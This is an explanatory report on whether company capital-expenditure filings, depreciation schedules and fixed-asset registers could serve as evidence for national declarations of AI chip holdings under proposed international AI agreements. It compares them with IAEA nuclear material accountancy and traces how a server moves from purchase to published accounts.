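# Capital Expenditure Filings and Fixed-Asset Registers as Evidence of In-House AI Compute Holdings

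## Compute declarations and the company records that might support them

A compute declaration is a formal statement of the number, type and location of the artificial-intelligence chips a party holds. States that agreed to limit or monitor large-scale AI would make these declarations to a verifier, such as another state or an international inspectorate, which would have to decide whether to believe them. Chips are the natural thing to declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that advanced AI needs thousands of specialised processors, which take up a lot of room and have few other uses. Data and algorithms, by contrast, take up very little room, and electricity has many other uses.

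Companies own much of this hardware. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest US data-centre operators (often called hyperscalers), record the servers they buy as assets, spread the cost over several years and report the totals to shareholders and tax authorities. They would do this with or without an AI treaty. A verifier might therefore hope to check a state's declaration against its companies' accounts, much as a tax inspector checks declared income against bank statements. How useful that check would be depends on what the declaration and the accounts each include, and the two have less in common than one might expect.

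### What a state would declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it can be done safely. Each state would have to submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. For each cluster, the state would report the location, the type and quantity of chips, serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects between the chips.

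The duty applies to any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 processor (989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision), so three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues chose the threshold by working out what someone could do with that many unobserved. Running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level above which the draft requires monitoring of a training run. They need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the level above which it bans training.

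The draft also requires a state to give 14 days' notice before it transfers chips, and it counts a broken chip as working until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction. These rules make the register a stock account that records arrivals and departures. A verifier could audit it roughly as nuclear inspectors audit uranium, by checking that opening stock plus receipts minus removals equals the number of chips physically present.

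Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, consider much bigger holdings, with a deliberately vague threshold equal to the computing power of "thousands" of high-end chips. They distinguish declaring ownership of chips from declaring their use, which means handing over such things as the trained model, its training data and its code through technology that keeps them confidential. Declaring ownership is less sensitive, although a hostile state could use a list of data centres to choose military targets. That risk need not rule out declarations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

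Company accounts can provide evidence only about ownership, because a ledger records what a server cost but not what it computed. For some agreements, that would be enough. Baker and colleagues note that if states simply capped the computing power that each may own, a verifier could ask for ownership declarations and then concentrate on making sure that there were no large undeclared clusters.

The difference between 16 chips and several thousand matters a good deal because hyperscalers publish their figures in millions of dollars. A $500,000 cluster is about the size of the rounding on a single line. Five thousand H100s at the same price per chip would cost a little over $150 million, which could at least appear in the accounts, though it is still a small amount for companies of this size.

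### Correctness and completeness

A declaration must be correct, meaning that what the party declared is true, and complete, meaning that the party left out nothing it should have declared. Baker and colleagues took these two requirements from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and built their own verification scheme on them.

Suppose that a state declares 400,000 chips at twelve sites. Inspectors can visit the sites to test the declaration's correctness. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a procedure that he credits to the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declaration and the operator has to produce those chips. If *k* of *N* declared chips are missing and the inspectors pick *n*, the chance that the operator can produce all of them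 is roughly (1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 4,000 of the 400,000 missing, about 230 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

Inspectors need more checks when the violation involves a tiny share of the stock. Baker imagines a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, a deliberately very conservative figure, in which a serious violation involves between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Inspectors would need between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year to reach the same 90%. He roughly estimates that the IAEA already examines 140,000 items a year, so even this many checks is not absurd.

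Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors cannot sample items that were never declared. They can search the twelve declared sites for surplus chips. Baker suggests counting what is in the server rooms, examining the serial numbers, checking the building's layout for hidden rooms and watching what leaves during the visit. These methods do not help inspectors find an undeclared site.

The nuclear record suggests that undeclared sites are the main worry. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But the system was designed for declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. When the agency did investigate secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran, it was mainly or entirely because national intelligence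 services had tipped it off. A state that cheats will do so where detection is least likely, so a verifier who already counts declared chips well gains little from counting them better. Company accounts should therefore be judged mainly by how well they help show whether a declaration is complete.

Commercial paperwork has exposed a doubtful declaration at least once. Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for shielded radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. According to Baker, the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. The example is encouraging because whoever filled in those documents was presumably thinking about freight, not arms control. But it also involved luck, since the documents happened to state the material's purpose and the agency was already asking about it.

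### Three kinds of company record

When a company buys something that it will use for more than a year, it capitalises the purchase, meaning that it records the cost as an asset on its balance sheet instead of charging the whole amount against that year's profit. This spending is called capital expenditure, or capex. Land, buildings, servers and network equipment all go into one balance-sheet line, usually called property and equipment.

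The company then moves the cost into its expenses through a yearly charge called depreciation. The charge runs over the asset's useful life, a number of years that the company estimates. Under the simplest method, a $300,000 server with a useful life of six years depreciates by $50,000 a year, so its carrying amount after two years is $200,000. The carrying amount is the part of the original cost that the company has not yet charged to profit, and it does not measure how well the server works.

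Three kinds of record come out of this process, and they differ in how much they contain and in who may look at them.

| Record | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public filings (10-K and 10-Q) | Dollar totals for capex, property and equipment, and depreciation; the useful lives that the company assumes | Anyone |
| Depreciation schedules | Cost, start date and yearly charge for each asset or group of assets | Finance staff and auditors; tax authorities, usually in a version that follows tax rules |
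| Fixed-asset register | A line for each asset or group of assets, with cost, location, start date and disposal | Finance staff and auditors; tax authorities on request |

The 10-K is the annual report that a company listed in the United States files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. An outside auditor examines its financial statements, but only to a precision far coarser than the value of a single server. The 10-Q is a shorter report for each of the first three quarters of the year, and the auditor gives it only a lighter review. A foreign verifier can already read both without anyone's permission, but the disclosure rules require dollar amounts by broad class of asset. No rule requires a company to state how many AI chips it has, so a reader has to estimate the number from the dollars.

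A depreciation schedule shows how a company calculates its yearly depreciation charge. The company publishes the total and a sentence or two on useful lives, but keeps the schedule itself internal. The schedule is useful to a verifier mainly because it records when the equipment behind each block of cost went into service.

The fixed-asset register is the internal ledger from which the company builds up its balance-sheet total. Of the three records, it would help a verifier most, and it is the only one that resembles a compute declaration. It lists items and their locations, and it records additions and removals. A verifier could in principle compare the two and ask why a building in the register is missing from the declaration. But one line may cover a whole rack of servers, because the finance department has no particular reason to track how many chips are inside. Foreign inspectors also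 have no right to see the register unless an agreement grants it.

### What the literature has made of them

Proposals for registries of AI chips go back at least to 2023, when Shavit proposed verifying rules on the training of large models by monitoring the chips used for it. At about the same time, Baker wrote an annex on how an inspectorate might check national chip accounts. States would report to an international body the existence, location, technical specifications and identifiers of their advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Baker offers the scheme as a demonstration that methods from nuclear arms control could work, and says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion. The accounts are counts of physical objects, which inspectors confirm by looking at them. The closest he comes to commercial records is a proposal to monitor what chip factories buy, to catch undeclared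 purchases of materials or machines.

Scher and colleagues make more use of commercial records, which they would get from sellers. Under their plan, owners must report their holdings, and authorities then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Starting with sellers is sensible because there are few of them and many buyers, but the approach has at least two gaps. First, they estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the last legitimate sales record for those chips names the wrong owner. Second, when a company designs chips for its own use, as Google does with its Tensor Processing Units,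 there may be no sale of a finished processor to an outside customer, only payments to manufacturers and component suppliers. In both cases, the buyer's books might contain evidence that the seller's do not.

The literature on using company books to check compute declarations is thin. Baker and colleagues come closest. They note that many financial audits, like the IAEA, check whether a declaration is correct and complete, and they say that their framework draws on both traditions, citing a textbook for the IAEA and a dictionary for financial audits. They describe six "layers" of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, each of which could be sufficient on its own if properly built. They place financial audits instead in a list of 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either too narrow to settle any part of the problem or clearly possible to get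 around. They give audits two sentences, noting that one could check documents to see whether an organisation's cash flows add up, and that the documents could be forged, though whistleblower programmes would make this harder.

Baker and colleagues give the idea a little more support elsewhere in the same work, where they include finance, procurement and legal staff in a table of employees who would know about a hidden cluster. A company that wanted to keep such a cluster out of its books would need some of these people to help, or at least not to ask questions, and each of them is a possible witness. The work's recurring phrase "compute accounting" means accounting for what each chip was used for, not financial accounting. Akash Wasil and colleagues discuss financial intelligence in a 2024 survey of verification methods, but that involves watching payments for signs of a hidden project rather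 than reading a company's accounts.

So the two-sentence verdict remains largely unexamined, and it could be wrong in either direction. The records may be stronger evidence than it suggests. Companies began keeping them years before any agreement, for readers who have their own reasons to punish false entries, and a forger would have to make those entries agree with suppliers' invoices, bank payments and tax returns. But the records may also be weaker evidence than it suggests. In the cases that worry Baker and colleagues, a government organises the deception, and chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies may all take part. Such a government also runs the tax office and may have influence over the auditors. Even honest accounts are designed to inform investors and tax authorities about money, while a verifier needs information about chips. Can records made for those readers serve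 as evidence for a verifier, and if so, evidence of correctness, completeness, or both?

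## How nuclear material accountancy works

For more than fifty years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has treated account books as evidence. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, promise not to acquire them and to let the agency check what they do with their uranium and plutonium. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for these states' agreements with the agency. It makes material accountancy the fundamental method, with seals and cameras as supporting measures.

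The operator of a nuclear plant keeps its own records of the material, and the state passes a summary to inspectors. They therefore start from records written by the party they are inspecting, as someone verifying chip holdings would if they started from company accounts. Inspectors compare these records with other records and with the material itself, and each comparison makes a false entry harder to conceal.

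### From the plant to the agency

Each nuclear plant consists of one or more material balance areas. For each area, the operator must be able to determine how much nuclear material crosses the boundary and how much is inside. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can account for what enters and leaves without studying the step itself.

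The operator measures the material at key measurement points, such as inlets, outlets and stores, where it is in a measurable form. It uses these measurements to build its accounting records, which show every change in stock, batch by batch, with the date and the area that sent or received the material. It also keeps operating records of how the plant ran, which for a reactor include the heat it produced. A reactor creates plutonium as it runs, so inspectors can use the heat record to check how much plutonium the accounts should show. The operator must keep both sets of records for at least five years.

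The state reports each month's changes in stock to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time, the operator takes a physical inventory by finding and measuring everything in the area. The state then has 30 days to send the agency a balance and a list of every batch.

Inspectors first check that the reports agree with the operator's books and that the books agree with supporting documents, such as shipping papers and laboratory results. Then they check the material itself. The IAEA template allows them to make independent measurements, watch the operator calibrate its instruments and take duplicates of its samples. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation that passes through the container walls and send samples to the agency's laboratory in Austria.

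Inspectors cannot be at every site all year, so they leave seals and cameras behind. A seal joins a lid to its container so that opening the container leaves evidence. Some seals have a fibre-optic loop and log the time of every opening. If a seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors need not measure the contents again. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took anything, but inspectors then have to remeasure the contents.

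Inspectors can also check transfers between plants, because the shipper and the receiver each record them. In an example from the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022), the shipper declares 100 kg of material in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg. The 5 kg gap is a shipper–receiver difference, which both the accounts and the reports must show. The agency also matches the shipments one area reports against the receipts another reports, within and across borders, so an operator who reports a false shipment needs a receiver to report a matching false receipt.

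### The balance and its error

At the end of each period, the operator compares the stock that the books predict with the stock that it finds:

*MUF = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − measured closing stock*

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,200 kg and ships 1,150 kg. Its books then show 550 kg. If the operator measures 547 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF means the operator measured more than the books show.

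The equation is informative only if every term comes from a measurement. An operator that finds it hard to measure the plutonium in its waste might instead calculate it by subtracting the plutonium in the product from the plutonium that entered the process. The balance would then close perfectly every year, even if somebody were stealing plutonium, because the operator would have recorded any stolen material as waste.

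A plant can have a MUF of 3 kg even when no material has left it, because plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and filters and every instrument has some error. The operator and the agency combine the errors of all the measurements into a standard deviation for the whole balance, written σ<sub>MUF</sub>. They then check whether the MUF is too large for measurement error to explain, which usually means more than two or three standard deviations from zero. The IAEA glossary lists the expected error for each type of plant as a share of the material. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a waste store. In the 1970s, the agency derived these values from operating experience.

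Whether 1% is good enough depends on how much material would matter. The agency uses a measure called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235.

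Inspectors also need to detect a theft before the material can be turned into weapon components. The IAEA estimates that a state with its equipment ready could do this in 7 to 10 days with plutonium metal, one to three weeks with pure plutonium compounds, one to three months with plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. These conversion times determine the timeliness goals, which set how often inspectors need to check each kind of material.

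At a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium, the yearly balance is almost no help in detecting the theft of 8 kg of plutonium, one bomb's worth. If the plant handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1%, σ<sub>MUF</sub> is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An inspector who raised the alarm at two standard deviations would need to see an apparent loss of 160 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of an alarm is about 2.9% when 8 kg has been taken and 2.3% when nothing is missing.

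Real plants have had the same difficulty. In 2005, Sellafield in England could not account for 29.6 kg of plutonium, nearly four significant quantities. British officials said that this was an auditing matter with no real loss, and that the figure was within international standards for a plant of that type. They were probably right, but a careful thief would also try to keep the missing amount within those standards. Cleaning out the equipment doesn't always recover the missing material either. In 1969, when more than 40 kg was unaccounted for at a US weapons plant, staff flushed the vessels, sumps and catch basins and recovered less than a tenth of it.

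### What inspectors add at large plants

One remedy is to draw up the balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator gives the agency detailed stock data almost as soon as they are available, including an estimate of what is inside each piece of equipment. At the plant in the example, a month's throughput is about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. This figure leaves out the sometimes considerable error in estimating what is inside the equipment. More frequent balances help inspectors detect an abrupt theft sooner and much more easily.

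A slow theft remains difficult to detect. If each month's error were independent of the last, the errors would partly cancel, and the uncertainty over the year would be about 23 kg. But a badly calibrated tank produces the same error every month. If all the error is systematic, twelve monthly errors of 6.7 kg add up to the same 80 kg. Somebody who removes a little each month can keep the total loss within that uncertainty, however many balances the operator draws up.

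A thief can adjust the books to reflect the missing material, so that the loss counts as part of the MUF, and hope that it passes for measurement error. The agency calls this diversion into MUF. Alternatively, the thief can take material from a container and leave its entry in the books unchanged. The operator's balance then closes, and the agency's inspectors can find the theft only by measuring the container and comparing the result with the declared value. The agency calls this diversion into D, after its symbol for the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's.

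Entries for waste and losses need particular care. An operator that has removed 10 kg can report discarding an extra 10 kg as waste, which returns the MUF to normal. The IAEA glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners" and warns that they can conceal a theft if nobody verifies them.

For these reasons, a big plant needs many inspectors as well as seals and cameras. The template caps routine inspection at a plutonium plant at 30 × √*E* inspector-days a year, where *E* is the greater of the plant's stock and yearly throughput, in kilograms of plutonium. For 8,000 kg, the cap is almost 2,700 days, or about nine full-time inspectors. For a single reactor, it is 50 days.

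### Material that inspectors can count

Accountancy is much easier when the material comes in separate, intact objects, such as fuel assemblies or sealed canisters. The operator counts them, so the IAEA expects the MUF to be zero and investigates any other result. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the agency always expects some MUF. AI chips are also countable objects, so in principle their MUF should be zero.

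Inspectors don't need to examine every object. They choose the number to check, *n*, with the formula

*n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)*

where *N* is the number of objects, *β* is the chance of missing a theft that the agency will accept, and *D* is the smallest number of objects that a thief would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Take 500 canisters with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief needs four of them. For a 90% chance of catching the theft, inspectors must check 219 canisters, nearly half the total. Yonadav Shavit's serial-number checks for chips follow the same reasoning but can get by with a far smaller share of the stock, since a violation would involve thousands of missing chips and not four.

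An operator might defeat a count by replacing a fuel assembly with a dummy, borrowing one from another plant for the day of the inspection, or taking a little from every canister. Inspectors therefore check many of the sampled items quickly to find empty ones and measure a few precisely to find any with a little missing. Seals help because an unopened canister still holds what it held when inspectors last measured it.

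### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Before 1991, Iraq's declared nuclear material matched its records. Inspectors regularly checked it at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad where Iraq kept most of it. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter, because routine inspections under the template cover only the operator's records and agreed "strategic points".

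The accounts had been right about the material they covered, but this offered little reassurance. A balance starts with an opening stock and tracks changes to it, so material that a state never enters in the books can't cause a discrepancy in them.

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA took samples to check. Plutonium contains the isotope plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several operations in different years rather than one. The waste didn't match the declared plutonium either.

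The agency asked to see two sites where it suspected that North Korea kept more waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The analysis showed that the declaration was incomplete, but without access to the sites, the agency could not determine how much plutonium was missing. North Korea's records misdescribed a physical process, so anyone who could measure what the process left behind could contradict them.

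South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, after secretly building six nuclear weapons and taking them apart, and declared its stock of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors then had to determine whether the plant that made the uranium, which had run for years without outside supervision, had produced more than the country declared. They used the plant's old accounting and operating records to work out how much it could have made. At first the uranium-235 didn't balance, but after further work the agency concluded in 1993 that the plant's output was consistent with the declaration.

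The South African case is the closest to what a verifier might hope to do with company accounts. Plant staff had written most of the records to run the plant, years before anyone planned to show them to an inspector, and the records helped inspectors check completeness as well as correctness. But the conditions were favourable. The government had given up its weapons and wanted the agency to believe it, so it opened its sites and files. The inspectors could also rely on the physical law that uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant must leave in the product or the leftover uranium, or remain in the equipment, so any undeclared product leaves a gap elsewhere.

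### The Additional Protocol and its limits

The template had always covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its ability to check that declarations were complete. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to states' agreements.

Under the protocol, a state reports much more than its stock of material, including its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its trade in certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes at two hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. By the end of 2025, 144 countries had a protocol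 in force.

This is a considerable improvement, and it comes mainly from wider access, information about activities that come before or alongside the material, and evidence that a state would find hard to remove, with very little coming from better bookkeeping. A verifier looking for undeclared chips should probably also expect the first three to help more than better bookkeeping.

None of these duties applies in full to the United States or China. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, which accept safeguards only by voluntary offer. Each state gives the agency a list of eligible facilities, and the agency selects some to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusion for that year covered only material in the selected facilities, not either country as a whole. The agency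 found that this material had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow.

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, traces the US offer to the treaty talks of 1967, when Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear states complained that the draft was unfair because it imposed safeguards on them alone. The US agreement entered into force in 1980. The two countries that matter most for AI chips have thus never let an international body audit their whole stock of nuclear material, so an agreement that required full accounts of their chips would require more of them than nuclear safeguards do.

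### Features that give the books their force

The nuclear books persuade because of how other people can test them. Company accounts would need some equivalent of these features to carry similar weight:

1. The books count the thing that the agreement limits, and in the same unit. Operators record grams of plutonium, and the significant quantity is also a weight.
2. Every item or batch belongs to a defined area, and someone records each crossing of the boundary.
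3. The sender and the receiver record each transfer separately, and the verifier can see both records.
4. The closing stock comes from a physical inventory and not from the books.
5. The operator and the verifier know the size of the error and can compare it with the smallest amount that matters.
6. The verifier takes its own measurements and can examine the documents behind each entry, including entries for waste and losses.
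7. Reports arrive quickly compared with the time a cheat would need.
8. Seals and cameras, or something like them, preserve what the verifier learned at its last visit.
9. Evidence that the operator doesn't control, such as the americium in North Korea's plutonium, can reveal something that the books left out.

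## How a server passes from purchase to published accounts

Whereas a nuclear plant operator makes an entry when material crosses a boundary, a company makes entries for a server when its money or obligations change. These changes can happen months before or after the server arrives, starts work or leaves. For example, a company might order a rack of 72 AI chips for $3.6 million (a round figure for illustration) in January 2026, receive it in September, pay in November and have it ready for use at the start of January 2027.

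### Order and delivery

In January, the purchasing department issues an order for the rack that names the supplier, the model and the quantity. The order is one of the most informative documents about the rack for a verifier, but it has no effect on the balance sheet because it is a commitment, meaning a promise to pay for something the company doesn't yet control.

Companies disclose large commitments in the notes to their accounts. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June reports commitments of $707.0 billion, mostly for long-term supply agreements that reserve future production of data-centre equipment and of components for products Alphabet sells. The total had reached $924.4 billion by the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). A jump of $217 billion in three months is a useful early sign that a company plans to build a lot. But the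 total also covers electricity and video rights, and it includes only contracts with more than a year left to run, so it could omit an order for a rack due in eight months.

The rack arrives in September, and warehouse staff log the delivery. Before paying, the accounts department checks that the order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice agree, which accountants call a three-way match. This check serves roughly the same purpose as comparing shipper's and receiver's figures in nuclear accountancy, since the supplier's own books should contain a matching sale. The company now records a $3.6 million asset and an equal debt, although it will not pay until November.

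When a company is expanding quickly, the delay between delivery and payment can leave it with large unpaid bills for equipment. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had $29.1 billion of property and equipment on its books that it hadn't yet paid for, up from $15.1 billion six months earlier. Its cash flow statement shows $80.6 billion of purchases in that half-year. Adding the $14.0 billion rise in unpaid bills gives $94.6 billion, 17% more than the cash figure. Some of those bills are from builders rather than server makers, so the rise doesn't measure unpaid chips alone. Headlines about capex usually quote the cash figure, and readers who use it to estimate when chips arrived will tend to choose too late a date while spending is rising. Advance payments have the opposite effect.

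### Construction in progress

The rack now waits three months for power, cooling and network connections. Accountants call this stage construction in progress. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 uses the label "assets not yet in service" for assets not ready for their intended use, including data-centre buildings and servers still being built or assembled.

In June 2026, assets at this stage made up 29% of the original cost of all Alphabet's property and equipment. They totaled $122.8 billion, up from $78.6 billion the previous December. The total can include half-finished buildings, crated processors and racks that engineers are testing, and the company doesn't disclose how much of each it has. Under a treaty that limits chips, the processors would count from the day they arrived, if not earlier, but the depreciation charge would not yet include them.

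Construction in progress also tends to be the least detailed part of the internal records. The company may collect costs under a project code, such as "Building 4, phase 2", and assign them to individual assets only when the project finishes. Until then, an inspector who asked for a list of servers might get a list of the project's invoices. The server invoices would still help, because they normally show the model and quantity, but someone would have to separate them from invoices for construction materials such as concrete.

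### What the register contains

When the rack is ready, the finance department moves its cost out of construction in progress and creates an entry in the fixed-asset register. The cost includes whatever the company had to spend to get the rack working, such as freight, import duty and installation, so two identical racks at different sites can have different costs. Registers vary from company to company, but most have fields like these:

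| Field | What it normally contains | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Asset number and description | An internal number and a few words, such as "GPU rack" or "server equipment" | Shows the chip type only if somebody wrote it down |
| Cost and supplier | The capitalised cost, often with order and invoice numbers | Leads to documents that show model and quantity |
| Quantity | Often "1", even for a rack or a whole project | Rarely the number of chips |
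| Serial number | Optional, and usually that of the server or rack | Links the entry to a physical machine |
| Legal owner | The subsidiary that holds the asset | Helps to show which company, and perhaps which state, must declare it |
| Location | A site or building, sometimes a room | Can reveal a site missing from a declaration |
| Start date and useful life | When depreciation began and how long it will run | Limits which generation of chip the entry could include |
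| Accumulated depreciation | The part of the cost already charged to profit | Very little |
| Transfer and disposal | Date, destination or buyer, and any sale price | Supports the removals side of a chip balance |

A verifier most needs the serial number, chip type and site. Site is the field most likely to be filled in properly, because the company has other reasons to know where its equipment is. Many US counties tax business equipment, and insurers ask what is in each building. The finance department has much less need for the chip type and serial number, because it can calculate depreciation without them.

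Accounting software can hold these details, but companies choose whether to enter them. The standard asset record in SAP, one of the most widely used systems, has fields for a serial number, a quantity, a plant and a room. A company that buys 10,000 identical servers for one building could create 10,000 records or just one. The depreciation would be the same either way, and a single record requires much less data entry.

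Even a complete register entry usually covers a whole server without listing its individual processors. If one of the 72 processors fails and the supplier replaces it under warranty, the company has spent nothing and has no reason to update the register. The technicians who replaced it probably recorded the change in the separate inventory they use to find and repair machines. That inventory is likely to have more reliable serial numbers than the finance department's register, but worse information about cost and ownership. A verifier would want both records and a shared identifier, such as an asset tag number, to match their entries.

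The start date can rule out some chips, though it can't identify a server's chips on its own. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so servers that entered service in 2021 can't contain any unless someone has upgraded them since, even if the description field lists H100s.

### Chips that a company designs itself

When a company designs its own processor, the register shows what it paid to have the chip made and assembled into a server, including the profit margins of the manufacturers and any design partner. The entry leaves out the wages of the engineers who designed the chip, because US accounting rules generally require companies to expense research and development as it happens.

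Suppose a company spends $1 billion designing a chip and then $2 billion making 400,000 of them. The register will show only the $2 billion, or $5,000 per chip. If the company had bought equivalent chips, the price would have included a share of the seller's design costs and profit, so the register would show a larger sum for the same computing power. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) therefore look cheaper in Alphabet's accounts than Nvidia processors would, and a dollar of server cost represents different amounts of computing power at different companies.

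The research and development line can't make up for this, because it is a single figure that covers everything from chip design to software. Alphabet spent $35.3 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. A major chip programme would be very easy to miss in that total, although it would be hard to hide from the engineers working on it.

A company that has chips made to its own design knows how many it ordered from the factory. This helps a verifier, because the company's manufacturing records probably contain a more careful count of the chips than its finance records do. Processors that the company makes for customers complicate the count, because they go into inventory, not the fixed-asset register.

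### Depreciation, transfer and retirement

From January 2027, the example rack depreciates by $50,000 a month. Alphabet uses this method, starting when an asset is ready for its intended use and spreading the cost of servers and network equipment evenly, generally over six years. The company decides when a machine is ready, and the machine then depreciates at the same rate whether it is idle or in constant use.

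If the company moves the rack to another building in 2029, total cost and depreciation stay the same, so the published accounts don't change. Somebody should update the location in the register, but if that person forgets, the books still balance and the register lists the old building.

Moving the rack to a subsidiary abroad changes the internal records more, since one part of the group may sell it to another and issue an invoice. But the parent company's published consolidated accounts treat the group as a single business and exclude internal sales. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before a state transfers chips, but a company could ship thousands of them between countries, properly documented at both ends, with no visible effect on its published totals except perhaps in a yearly split by geography.

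At the end of 2032, the rack is fully depreciated. Its accumulated depreciation equals its original cost of $3.6 million, so its carrying amount is zero, though it may work as well as ever. If the company keeps it running, the rack stays in gross cost, the total original cost of everything still on the books, but adds nothing to net property or the yearly depreciation charge.

When the company scraps the rack, it removes $3.6 million from both gross cost and accumulated depreciation. Profit and net property don't change, so the finance department loses little by recording the disposal late or not at all. Until it records the disposal, the register lists machines that no longer exist, which would make chips appear to be missing in a chip balance when the company had scrapped them.

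The opposite mistake, a register that omits working chips, would worry a verifier more. Some companies remove fully depreciated assets from their books to keep the totals tidy. Alphabet does this with acquired patents and customer relationships, though its stated policy for property and equipment contains no such rule. A company that removed working servers this way would break no promise to its investors, who care little about machines with no book value.

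### What survives in the published accounts

In its 10-K or 10-Q, the company combines the rack with hundreds of thousands of other assets. The table compares three companies' figures, in billions of dollars. Alphabet's figures come from its June 2026 report, and Microsoft's come from its report for the quarter to March (Microsoft, 2026). Amazon's are for December 2025 and come from Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment*. Gross cost includes assets not yet in service. For Alphabet and Microsoft, it is the sum of amounts that they report separately.

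| | Alphabet, June 2026 | Amazon, December 2025 | Microsoft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line that contains servers | Technical infrastructure, 247.2 (about 60% servers and network equipment) | Servers and networking equipment, 172.5 | Computer equipment and software, a line in the annual report only |
| Other property in service | Office space, 50.6; corporate and other, 6.5 | Land and buildings, 155.1; heavy equipment, 65.5; other equipment, 63.4; other assets, 5.8 | Land, buildings, leasehold improvements and furniture, in the annual report only |
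| Assets not yet in service | 122.8 | 71.7 | No separate line |
| Gross cost | 427.1 | 534.1 | 395.0 |
| Accumulated depreciation | 105.9 | 177.1 | 111.7 |
| Net property and equipment | 321.2 | 357.0 | 283.2 |
| Useful life of servers | Generally six years | Five to six years | Up to six years |
| Geographic split (annual) | US and international | US and other countries | By location of the controlling legal entity |

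Meta's annual report is similar to Amazon's in this respect. It has one line for servers and network assets and another for construction in progress, and it splits long-lived assets between the United States and the rest of the world. Meta depreciates most of its servers over 5.5 years.

None of these lines shows how many chips a company holds or what they cost. The narrowest, Amazon's $172.5 billion, covers AI servers, ordinary web servers, storage machines and the switches that connect them. Amazon could change the mix completely without changing the total. Alphabet's share is also rounded. If "approximately 60%" could mean anything from 57.5% to 62.5%, the cost of its servers and network equipment could be anything from $142 billion to $154 billion. The $12 billion difference would buy about 25,000 clusters of 16 chips, the size at which the draft treaty's reporting duty begins.

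The level of detail also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Stock Analysis on Net has no separate figure for Amazon's servers before 2024. For the end of 2023, the nearest figure is $185.0 billion for all equipment, from processors to warehouse machinery. The present breakdown is much better, but a verifier couldn't assume that Amazon would keep publishing it, or that a company with something to hide would volunteer one.

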